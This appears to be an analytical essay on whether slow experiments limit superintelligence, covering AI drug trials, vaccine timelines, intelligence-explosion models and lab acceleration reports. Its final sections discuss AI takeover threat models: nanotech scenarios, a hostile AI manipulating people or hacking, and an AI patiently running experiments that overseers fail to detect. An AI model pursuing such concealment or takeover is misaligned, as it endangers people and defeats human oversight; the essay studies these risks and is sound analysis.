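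Rentosertib is the best-known test case because Insilico used AI both to choose its target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It is meant for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a Phase II trial in China, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Existing drugs mostly slow the decline, so an improvement would be remarkable.

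But each group had only about 18 patients. Based on the published margins of error, the difference of 119 millilitres is uncertain by about 130 either way, so it could be due to chance. The trial was mainly designed to test safety and was too small to show whether the drug works. Getting results also took much longer than the treatment itself, which lasted less than three months. Insilico announced the first dose in June 2023 and the first results in November 2024, 17 months later.

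Two other medicines have got further, though AI played a smaller part in them. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers used mainly physics-based simulation, with some machine learning, to find a better molecule for a known target. An approved drug had already shown that this target mattered, so they did not have to discover what causes the disease.

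*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck the most notable late-stage case. An algorithm compares a patient's tumour with her healthy cells and chooses up to 34 mutations, and Moderna makes a personal mRNA vaccine against them. In 2026 the companies announced that a Phase III trial in melanoma, which began in 2023, had met its goals. Patients who got the vaccine with Merck's drug Keytruda stayed free of the cancer for longer than those who got Keytruda alone. The algorithm can design a new medicine for each patient very quickly, but doctors needed about three years to find out whether such medicines keep cancer from coming back.

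Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, lists VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get beyond an early trial. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after promising signs on brain scans did not last. Ordinary drugs often fail in the same way, so a few cases prove little about whether AI improves the success rate, but they do show that AI has not yet removed the uncertainty that makes Phase II necessary.

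### More candidates for the same trials

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who invests in young biotechnology companies and believes in AI, argued in October 2026 that AI will make drug development less productive for the next three to five years. As Pearlman summarises the argument, AI lets small teams do design work that once took a large company. But the models work best on targets that scientists already understand, so many of the new drug candidates are aimed at the same few targets. Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. These programmes will compete for the same patients, animal-testing facilities and factories.

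His conclusion is about investors' returns, and he accepts that patients could still gain, because the best of a hundred similar drugs is probably better than the best of five. But the hundredth drug for a popular target doesn't help people whose disease has no good target. A superintelligence would help them more by finding new targets, which present systems do badly.

Crowding also doesn't have to slow every trial, because researchers can use patients more efficiently. Suppose 500 people with a rare disease are willing to join trials in a year. Separate trials, each with 50 patients on a drug and 50 on a placebo, could test five drugs. A single trial with one shared placebo group of 50 could test nine. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial used this design for patients in hospital with Covid-19. Three months after the first patient joined, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved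 the lives of many who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

### How long the Covid-19 vaccines needed

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good case for judging how much delay comes from thinking, because designing it took two days. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's design on January 13. American regulators authorised it about eleven months later, on December 18.

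| Period in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 to January 13 | 2 | Designing the vaccine |
| January 13 to March 16 | 63 | Making and checking a first batch, and getting permission to inject it |
| March 16 to July 27 | 133 | Testing doses and safety in small trials, making more vaccine and preparing a large trial |
| July 27 to November 16 | 112 | Recruiting about 30,000 people, giving them two doses and waiting for some to fall ill |
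| November 16 to December 18 | 32 | Collecting more safety data, and the regulators' review |

A superintelligence that did only the design, and did it instantly, would have saved two of the 342 days. The design was that quick only because researchers had already done the slow experiments. Some had learned from the related MERS virus how to hold the spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine, and others had spent years finding out how to get mRNA into cells without causing a violent immune reaction.

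The rest of the time had several causes. The body needed 28 days between doses and about two weeks after the second to build up immunity, so the trial began counting illnesses 42 days after a person's first injection. Recruitment took until October 22. How quickly participants fell ill depended on the infection rate, which the companies could not responsibly raise. By November 16 there had been 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to reach that number. Manufacturing would normally have added many months after the trial, but the US government paid Moderna to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

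Regulation accounts for part of the last month and some of the earlier delay. The Food and Drug Administration wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their second dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei uses these vaccines to argue that trials can go much faster when a treatment works well. He says mRNA vaccines won approval in nine months and arguably should have won it in about two. He is presumably counting from the first injection in both cases, since nine months fits the time from that injection in March to authorisation in December.

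Two months would have been just enough to show that the vaccine worked, if everything else had been ready. Imagine that 30,000 people had all received their first injection on the same day, half of them getting the vaccine and half the placebo. The counting of illnesses would start on day 42, which leaves 18 days. In the real trial, people in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 per year. At that rate, the 15,000 people on placebo would have had

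15,000 × 0.0565 × 18/365 ≈ 42

cases by day 60, compared with two or three among the vaccinated. A useless vaccine would have left the two groups with similar numbers, so this would have been convincing.

In March 2020, however, Moderna had made only enough vaccine for a small trial of 45 people, not the 30,000 doses that a large trial required. It also didn't know which dose to use. The small trial compared three, and a fifth of the people on the highest one had severe reactions, so starting with a large trial might have given thousands of people too much. The required two months of safety data after the second dose would alone have stretched the large trial to about three months. Amodei could reply that this rule caused more deaths than it prevented, and during a pandemic he may be right. A few more weeks of data would not have revealed the vaccine's most serious known side effect anyway,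 a rare inflammation of the heart that doctors noticed in 2021 after millions of people had been vaccinated.

The vaccine could have gone from design to proof in about five months instead of eleven, with the safety rule still in place, if factories, volunteers and the right dose had been ready in advance. The first batch would have taken 63 days of those five months. Saving this time would have required money, preparation and regulators willing to let a large trial start early, but not much intelligence.

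Researchers could have avoided waiting for infections by deliberately infecting volunteers. British scientists first did this with Covid-19 in early 2021, and about half of the unvaccinated volunteers they exposed became infected. A few dozen people in each group would be enough to test a good vaccine this way. But the volunteers were young and healthy, so researchers would have learned little from such a trial about how well a vaccine protects older people.

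### Why strong effects shorten trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the arithmetic supports this. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to a quarter, and roughly the same holds for the number of illnesses a vaccine trial has to wait for. If a vaccine prevents 30% of cases, 41% of the illnesses in the trial will be in the vaccinated group. A trial needs about 250 illnesses to distinguish this from the even split expected if the vaccine did nothing. If a vaccine prevents 95% of cases, about nine illnesses are usually enough, because nearly all of them will be in the placebo group. With the same number of participants, the trial of the weaker vaccine would have to run about 17 times as long.

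A superintelligence that designed much stronger drugs would make trials much shorter, even under the same rules, but only if some patients reach the outcome being measured early. If a drug given at age 50 is supposed to prevent a disease that never appears before 60, nobody in either group will be ill after five years, however good the drug is and however many people take it. Researchers then have to wait ten years or find an early marker, which is something they can measure soon that reliably predicts the later outcome.

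### Early markers of later outcomes

A marker can predict an outcome well and still be useless for judging a treatment. Fever is a sign of a serious infection, and aspirin lowers it without killing the bacteria. To validate a marker, researchers have to show that treatments which improve it also improve the outcome, and that usually takes several trials that measure both.

Judging drugs by an early sign of benefit has worked very well for HIV. In the 1990s, researchers showed that when drugs reduced the amount of virus in the blood, patients took longer to develop AIDS and lived longer. Regulators could then approve new HIV drugs after months of blood tests instead of waiting to count deaths.

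The best-known failure of a marker came to light in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1989. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors had for years prescribed drugs that made the heartbeat regular. In the trial the drugs did that, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Even a well-validated marker may mislead when a new treatment works in a different way. For example, statins prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL cholesterol. The hormones in the Women's Health Initiative lowered it too, yet the women who took them had more heart disease.

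Validating a new marker for a ten-year outcome seems to require at least one ten-year trial, but sometimes that trial has already been run. If researchers froze blood samples at the start of an old trial and know what happened to the participants, a superintelligence could look for markers in the samples and check them against the outcomes within weeks. There are dozens of such trials for heart disease and many cancers.

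No treatment has been shown to slow human ageing as a whole, so there are hardly any proven cases for checking whether a quick measure of ageing works. Biologists have built "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, and some of them predict quite well who will die sooner. The CALERIE trial assigned about 220 healthy adults either to eat much less than usual for two years or to carry on as before. According to one clock, the people who ate less aged 2 to 3% more slowly, but two other clocks showed no significant change. Researchers can't tell which result is right until they know how long the participants live.

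A superintelligence might get around part of this problem by testing a strong enough drug on very old people. Roughly one in ten people in their late eighties dies within a year. If a drug halved that risk, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have about 50 deaths in the treated group after a year and 100 in the other, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. This would show that the drug reduces deaths at that age, but not whether people who start taking it at 40 would live to 150.

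## Experiments in AI research

AI researchers can test a change to a model as fast as their computers can run the test, whereas a trial of an ageing treatment has to wait for people to age. The difference matters because, in Kelly's view, a machine could not make itself much smarter just by thinking about its own design and would have to build and test new versions of itself.

Few AI researchers would disagree that AI progress requires experiments. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts which changes will improve a model, so developers try many and keep the ones that help. This shows that a machine could not improve itself by thought alone, but not that it would improve slowly. How fast it improved would depend on how long the experiments take and how many chips they need.

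### How long an AI experiment takes

In an AI experiment, researchers train a model, test one, or do both. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different way of connecting a model's layers would help it learn. She trains two small models that differ only in how their layers are connected, using the same text for both, and compares how well they predict text that was not in the training data. She needs no cells, volunteers or safety approval, and unlike a biologist working with mice, she can make exact copies of what she is studying.

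Training a language model takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 million parameters that learns from 2 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100, a common chip in AI data centres, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single chip would finish in 50 minutes. A model with a thousand times as many parameters and a thousand times as much text needs a million times as many operations. One chip would take 95 years, and 10,000 chips that shared the work perfectly would take three and a half days. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because training proceeds in steps and each step starts from the result of the one before.

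Testing a model can be slow too. If each programming task in a test takes an AI agent eight hours, the test takes eight hours even when all the tasks run at once.

An AI researcher who finds a way to train models with half the compute can then run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips, an advantage that no biological experiment shares.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

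A software intelligence explosion is a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except the chips, including a model's design, training method and training data, and the programs that let it use tools.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with an AI that can do every task in AI research. Training such a system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it could afterwards run a huge number of copies. Forethought estimated that number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model in 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million of them would do the work of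 only a few thousand people. But the compute needed to run them would fall. The efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, and Forethought guessed that automated researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

What happens next depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out. In Forethought's toy model, one AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last, three times as many in one case in the table and one and a half times as many in the other.

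| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if they triple | Time | Papers needed if they rise by half | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, progress keeps slowing. If it needs only half again as many, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. With a first doubling of two months, all the doublings together then take less than 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, however many there are. Real software would reach some physical limit along the way, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

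Outside the toy model, Forethought measures the same thing with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Forethought raised its own estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out some improvements, such as entirely new abilities. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because all the past gains came while researchers were getting far more compute each year.

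That range includes both an explosion and a fizzle. If the first doubling took a month and r stayed at 2, all later doublings would fit into the next two and a half months. If the first doubling took a month but r were 0.5, software would become eight times as good in seven months, and the next doubling would take another eight. So the evidence does not show that an explosion would happen, although Forethought thinks it decently likely. Even a fizzle could begin with fast progress. With the same first doubling and r at 0.7, software would become about thirty times as good in ten months.

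Forethought also considers the months developers spend training each new generation of their largest models. If a discovery made training 30 times as efficient, developers could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Training runs could therefore keep getting shorter, and Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### The compute bottleneck

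Tom Davidson, who helped write Forethought's report, thinks the best objection to it is that experiments need compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) sets out the sceptics' argument before answering it. Better researchers can design better experiments, but eventually they would get all they could from their chips, and adding more researchers would not help. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would slow.

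Sceptics quantify this with the CES function, using AI labour and compute as the two inputs. Epoch AI used a figure from studies of American factories, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about six times as fast. Other estimates from the wider economy imply a maximum speed-up of between about 2 and 100 times.

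Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. In the factory studies, the ratio of workers to equipment typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of AI labour by thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare two imaginary versions of a company, one in which everyone was as good as its best employee and one in which everyone was as good as its median employee. The median guess was that the first would make progress six times as fast as the second. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but cleverer workers would hardly increase a factory's output sixfold.

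He also points out that AI researchers have several ways to make progress and need only one of them to work. Some, such as giving a finished model better tools or instructions, take little compute. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models teach researchers much, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that such experiments became scarcer over the past decade, because developers' largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet progress did not slow. This is weaker evidence than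 he suggests, because the leading companies were buying far more chips throughout that decade, and each may have kept enough for its own large experiments.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value within that range matters little until AI labour has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. But it matters sooner on his own formula, where a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, by which he means that within a year, and without new hardware, better software achieves as much as multiplying training compute by 100,000 would have done.

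### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then examined how much more compute the companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

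The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. The second is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The first estimate treats raw compute as the input, and the second uses experiments near the size of the largest models. The same history can support both. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Its use of compute has risen much more than the price has fallen, so compute seems to replace researchers easily. But suppose its largest model now also takes 100 times as much compute to train. Each researcher can then run the same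 number of large experiments as before, but each one costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company has paid the higher price and not replaced any experiments with researchers, so neither seems able to replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

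The two estimates make different assumptions about whether small experiments can replace large ones, so more observations of the same kind would not show which estimate is right. If small experiments can replace large ones, a software intelligence explosion is plausible. Otherwise, Whitfill and Wu calculate that it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider unlikely.

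### A company with one week

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three hypothetical companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Like the staff of a leading AI company that has grown quickly | The level of the world's 100 best |
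| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The post compares three imaginary AI companies. SlowCorp has a week to do its research and NormalCorp has a year. AutomatedCorp also has a year, but its researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so the year feels like 50 to them. SlowCorp has plenty of chips but hardly any time to think about what to run on them, and most people would expect it to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. If losing that much labour makes progress ten times slower, the post argues, gaining at least as much should make it at least ten times faster, and its best guess is 20 times.

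Sceptics who think automated researchers would hardly speed up AI research have to explain why human researchers happen to be just fast and clever enough to get nearly everything out of their chips. The post gives the example of aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and have similar computers. They could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that researchers as fast as humans would barely help.

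Sceptics can explain this, though, by arguing that a sensible company balances its spending on staff and chips. A farmer with the right amount of water for her field would lose most of her wheat if she had a hundredth as much, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. The post answers that the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and that both compute and labour remained useful throughout. That makes it unlikely that progress depends on a narrow balance between them. But if the relevant input is the number of large experiments, it may have grown very little.

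One commenter on the post asks whether developers could have invented reasoning models by running endless experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A model that small may be unable to learn to reason however researchers train it, in which case the experiments would have shown nothing. If an ability appears only in large models, extra thinking can't make up for experiments on them.

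The post's tenfold and twentyfold figures are guesses, and the thought experiment provides no measurements to check them against. Developers could partly test them by giving some teams the same compute but far less time, and measuring how much less they achieved.

### Reports from three companies in late 2026

By late 2026 some evidence had come from inside the companies. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed two weeks later. Google DeepMind gave its account in October, and its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different one in an interview at the end of November.

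| Company | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How fast its models improve on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Google DeepMind, October | How fast its models rise on its own capability index | No significant speed-up |
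| Google DeepMind, November | Kavukcuoglu's judgement | AI's help in building its successors is a major factor in recent gains |

METR's figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so the models may have improved less at work that is harder to grade. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check METR's reasons because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

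OpenAI measured how much work its agents can finish, not how fast its models improve. Success rates also varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Still, a rise from 23% to 46% can make a large difference to projects with several tasks. If a project consists of four such tasks and success at each is independent, the chance that agents finish all four unaided rises from about 0.3% to 4.5%.

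Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed one model's unusually good score to more compute and investment in its organisation. Kavukcuoglu's later remarks, reported by The News International, are hard to reconcile with this, unless things changed quickly or he counts some work as AI's help that the October figures would not show as a speed-up. The October account is at least based on an index, while his remarks come from an interview.

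None of this isolates compute as the limit. To do that, a company would have to change the amount of labour while keeping compute fixed, or the other way round. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training Anthropic's main models as the cause of the speed-up, but the compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew a great deal. If AI makes each researcher several times as productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give her several times as much compute to test her ideas. He uses a model in which

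progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, 55% of the credit goes to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to compute. But Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, not its records. If extra chips became much more expensive as the company used more of them, AI's share would be larger.

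Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. Software progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, she thinks the labour multiple must by now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

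If Cotra is right, researchers who work ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress, which suggests that compute is a bottleneck. But she got the figure of ten by assuming that compute matters as much as labour, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The staff's figure doesn't depend on the model, although programmers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months. That finding applies to a company that can keep buying chips, but it is little evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute between uses. Publishing this regularly would at least replace Whitfill and Wu's one-third figure and Tadepalli's inference with real numbers.

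### Skills that need practice

Even if compute does not stop an intelligence explosion and AI quickly becomes superhuman at AI research, it would not necessarily be superhuman at everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of data as a separate possible bottleneck, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it would be the decisive one.

Reed thinks that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. They are excellent programmers partly because the internet is full of programs, and a computer can run a new one to see whether it works. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice. There are many books about negotiation and biographies of presidents, but hardly any complete records of what negotiators and presidents did from hour to hour and what came of it. Reed compares learning from these books to learning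 chess from commentary without seeing the games. An AI system that could learn more from each example would still lack the examples it needs.

Reed does not think simulated practice would fill the gap. An AI in a data centre could invent a test of how well its successor runs a restaurant, but it could not tell whether a better score meant a better restaurant. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and Reed expects an isolated AI to become superb at its own tests and little else. He cites a programming benchmark on which almost half of the solutions accepted by an automatic grader would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. In a market, some of the data also do not exist until customers choose what to buy. Reed concludes that superintelligence will come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which takes time, and not from an isolated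 AI improving itself in a data centre.

The best reply is that a superintelligence would not need practice in every field if it could learn new ones quickly. A gifted chemist with no practice in biology needs only years to become an expert in it. Reed answers that nobody could develop an excellent learning method in a data centre without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But developers already have records from hundreds of fields. They could leave chemistry out of a model's training, then measure how much chemistry data it needs to become competent, and do the same with law, chess and engineering. A method that learned each of these quickly would probably learn restaurant management quickly too, although fields with good records may be easier to learn.

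An AI would also gain experience on the job much faster than a person. If 100,000 copies each spent a day helping customers and pooled what they learned, they would gain more than 270 years of experience that day. This considerably weakens Reed's conclusion for skills that give quick feedback, such as selling or answering the phone. Pooling experience helps much less with skills whose results take a long time to appear. If each copy opened a restaurant, they would still have to wait five years to learn which restaurants survived that long.

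Reed is therefore probably right that an AI skilled at AI research would not instantly become skilled at everything, but Reed's suggestion that the gap would always take long to close is probably wrong.

### From chips to cells

The same distinction determines how far fast progress in AI would carry over to medicine or materials. Better software would immediately help biologists by making AI better at reading existing evidence, choosing experiments and building simulations. Better control programs would help robots do more kinds of laboratory work. But AI research could become explosive because each improvement makes the next experiment cheaper, and this is mostly missing in biology, where a better microscope speeds up later research but doesn't make cells grow faster.

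Experiments differ enormously in latency. A researcher who has to run 20 of them one after another needs about 17 hours if each trains the small language model described earlier, 20 weeks if each takes a week in a dish of cells, and 50 years if each follows mice through a lifespan of two and a half years.

A software intelligence explosion would also run into physical limits. Once AI had found most of the software improvements possible on existing chips, it would need more or better chips to go much further, and factories that make advanced chips take years to build.

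The faster an intelligence explosion, the less new physical evidence would accumulate during it. If AI went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in eight months, as in the faster version of Forethought's toy model, a mouse born on the first day would have lived about a quarter of its life. Patients who joined a five-year trial that day would have more than four years to go. The superintelligence would understand the existing biological data far better than anyone before it, but it would have only eight months of new data.

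## Whether slow experiments make a superintelligence less dangerous

Kelly began his 2008 post on The Technium by telling readers that they didn't have to worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, and ended by telling them to relax. But he was describing a wonderful future that would arrive late, and he never mentioned a hostile machine. The claim that slow experiments make a superintelligence less dangerous needs a longer argument, which is that a superintelligence that wanted to overpower humanity would need technology that doesn't exist yet, and could develop it only through experiments. The experiments would take months or years and people could notice them, so people would have time to stop it.

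### Nanotechnology within days

In the scenario Kelly was answering, a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and sends rush orders to commercial laboratories. Two days after that, it has a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (machines assembled from precisely placed atoms). The enthusiasts in Kelly's post hope that such machines will cure cancer and abolish death.

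Yudkowsky (2022) tells a similar story in *AGI Ruin*. He claims that a sufficiently powerful AI with a moderately good connection to the outside world would not find it difficult to become independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the AI also orders from laboratories and gets help from somebody who doesn't know the customer is an AI, but it ends up with nanotechnology that kills everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound, so a real superintelligence might find a better plan. But the plan has to be achievable to serve as a lower bound, and in his example every step works the first time.

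One part of the scenario looks more plausible now than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2. However, AlphaFold needed a large archive of measured proteins, and no comparable archive exists for artificial nanomachines, because chemists have built only very simple ones. titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* traces the idea to Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed in 1991 that tiny gears, belts and manipulators could assemble materials molecule by molecule. Experimenters have since moved single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but they are still very far from building a factory that works this way.

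A superintelligence would therefore almost certainly have to run experiments before it had anything like this, and Kelly is right to doubt that it could finish within days. But even though a delay of a few months would prove the scenario wrong, it wouldn't make anyone much safer.

### Thirty years of trial and error

Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, puts the delay at thirty years or more. He grants that the AI might be far cleverer than all of humanity together, but says it would run on motionless computers and depend on people to carry out its experiments. He therefore bases his estimate on the history of human inventions. Engineers designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but they could draw on decades of work in aviation, and inventions without such a base took much longer.

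His estimate depends heavily on which dates he picks. He counts 27 years for the aeroplane, ending with mass production, but one commenter points out that armies flew huge numbers of aircraft in the First World War, about 15 years after the first flight. He counts 40 years for the atomic bomb, starting with Einstein's theory of relativity, but the bomb fell on Hiroshima less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938.

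Sokolsky also keeps the estimate at thirty years no matter how clever the AI is. By Amdahl's law, this would be right only if human inventors had spent nearly all of that time waiting for experiments and construction, and hardly any of it pursuing wrong ideas, raising money or working on something else.

Sokolsky's argument about supply chains is better. An AI that killed everybody too early would lose its electricity and spare parts. It needs power stations and chip factories, and even a pencil requires loggers, railways, graphite mines and rubber plantations. Sokolsky quotes another LessWrong user, who explains that no factory runs entirely without people, that workers have to adjust the machines before a factory can make something new, and that a chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw material.

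Sokolsky still expects the AI to destroy humanity once it no longer needs people. He expects it to cooperate for decades first, while people gradually let it run their supply chains. He hopes people can use those decades to manage the AI's dealings with the physical world more carefully.

Commenters disputed the figure of thirty years more than the need for experiments. One agreed that an AI can't build robots by magic, but doubted that humanity would survive for more than a year after the release of an AI that could plan and reason as well as most accountants. This commenter promised a detailed explanation, but apparently deactivated the account before publishing it. Another thought that an AI might be slow if it had to work in secret, but would develop technology much faster than people do if humans cooperated with it. This is a problem for anyone who finds slow experiments reassuring,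 because most people would want to cooperate with an AI that was curing diseases.

### Harm that needs no new science

A hostile system might not need to invent anything. Several commenters on *Contra EY* mention hacking, and others suggest that an AI could turn people against each other. Sokolsky had considered some such possibilities, including tricking a government into believing it was under nuclear attack. He replied that people can already do these things, so an AI would increase the danger only somewhat. But as one commenter objected, few people can do them and those few rarely want to, so an AI that was both able and willing would increase the danger a great deal.

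Manipulating people takes practice too, but an AI could try thousands of approaches in online conversations, and a failed attempt would barely set it back. A conversation lasts minutes, so the slow metabolism of cells offers no protection here. Sokolsky doubts that this would be enough to steer the war in Ukraine from the internet. He has a point, since a person who signs a petition after talking to a chatbot is still far from obeying it in a war. Governments could also have their own AI advisers, and many military systems are not connected to the public internet.

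In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022), a prominent AI safety researcher, also finds Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story very unlikely, but he takes little comfort from that. He thinks that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed them "in more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. He also thinks AI might go from only doing research to controlling armed robots everywhere in less than a year.

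One reply is that an AI that wanted to outlast humanity would need more than the ability to cause a catastrophe. It would need robots and factories to keep itself running, and building those takes time. This is a good reason to expect a self-interested AI to be careful at first. But the need for robots and factories offers no protection against an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or against one that takes control of governments and keeps people at work. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a hostile AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open, and their critics have not settled it either.

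### Patience and ordinary-looking experiments

If a hostile system does need experiments, it may be willing to wait for them. A delay then helps people only to the extent that they might discover what it is doing. Suppose they have a 2% chance of finding out in any given month. Over three years, the chance that they find out is

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52%.

If the monthly chance of catching the AI is only 0.1%, the chance of catching it at some point in the same three years is less than 4%. Slow experiments would give people 36 opportunities to catch the AI in both cases, but those opportunities help very little if nobody knows what to look for.

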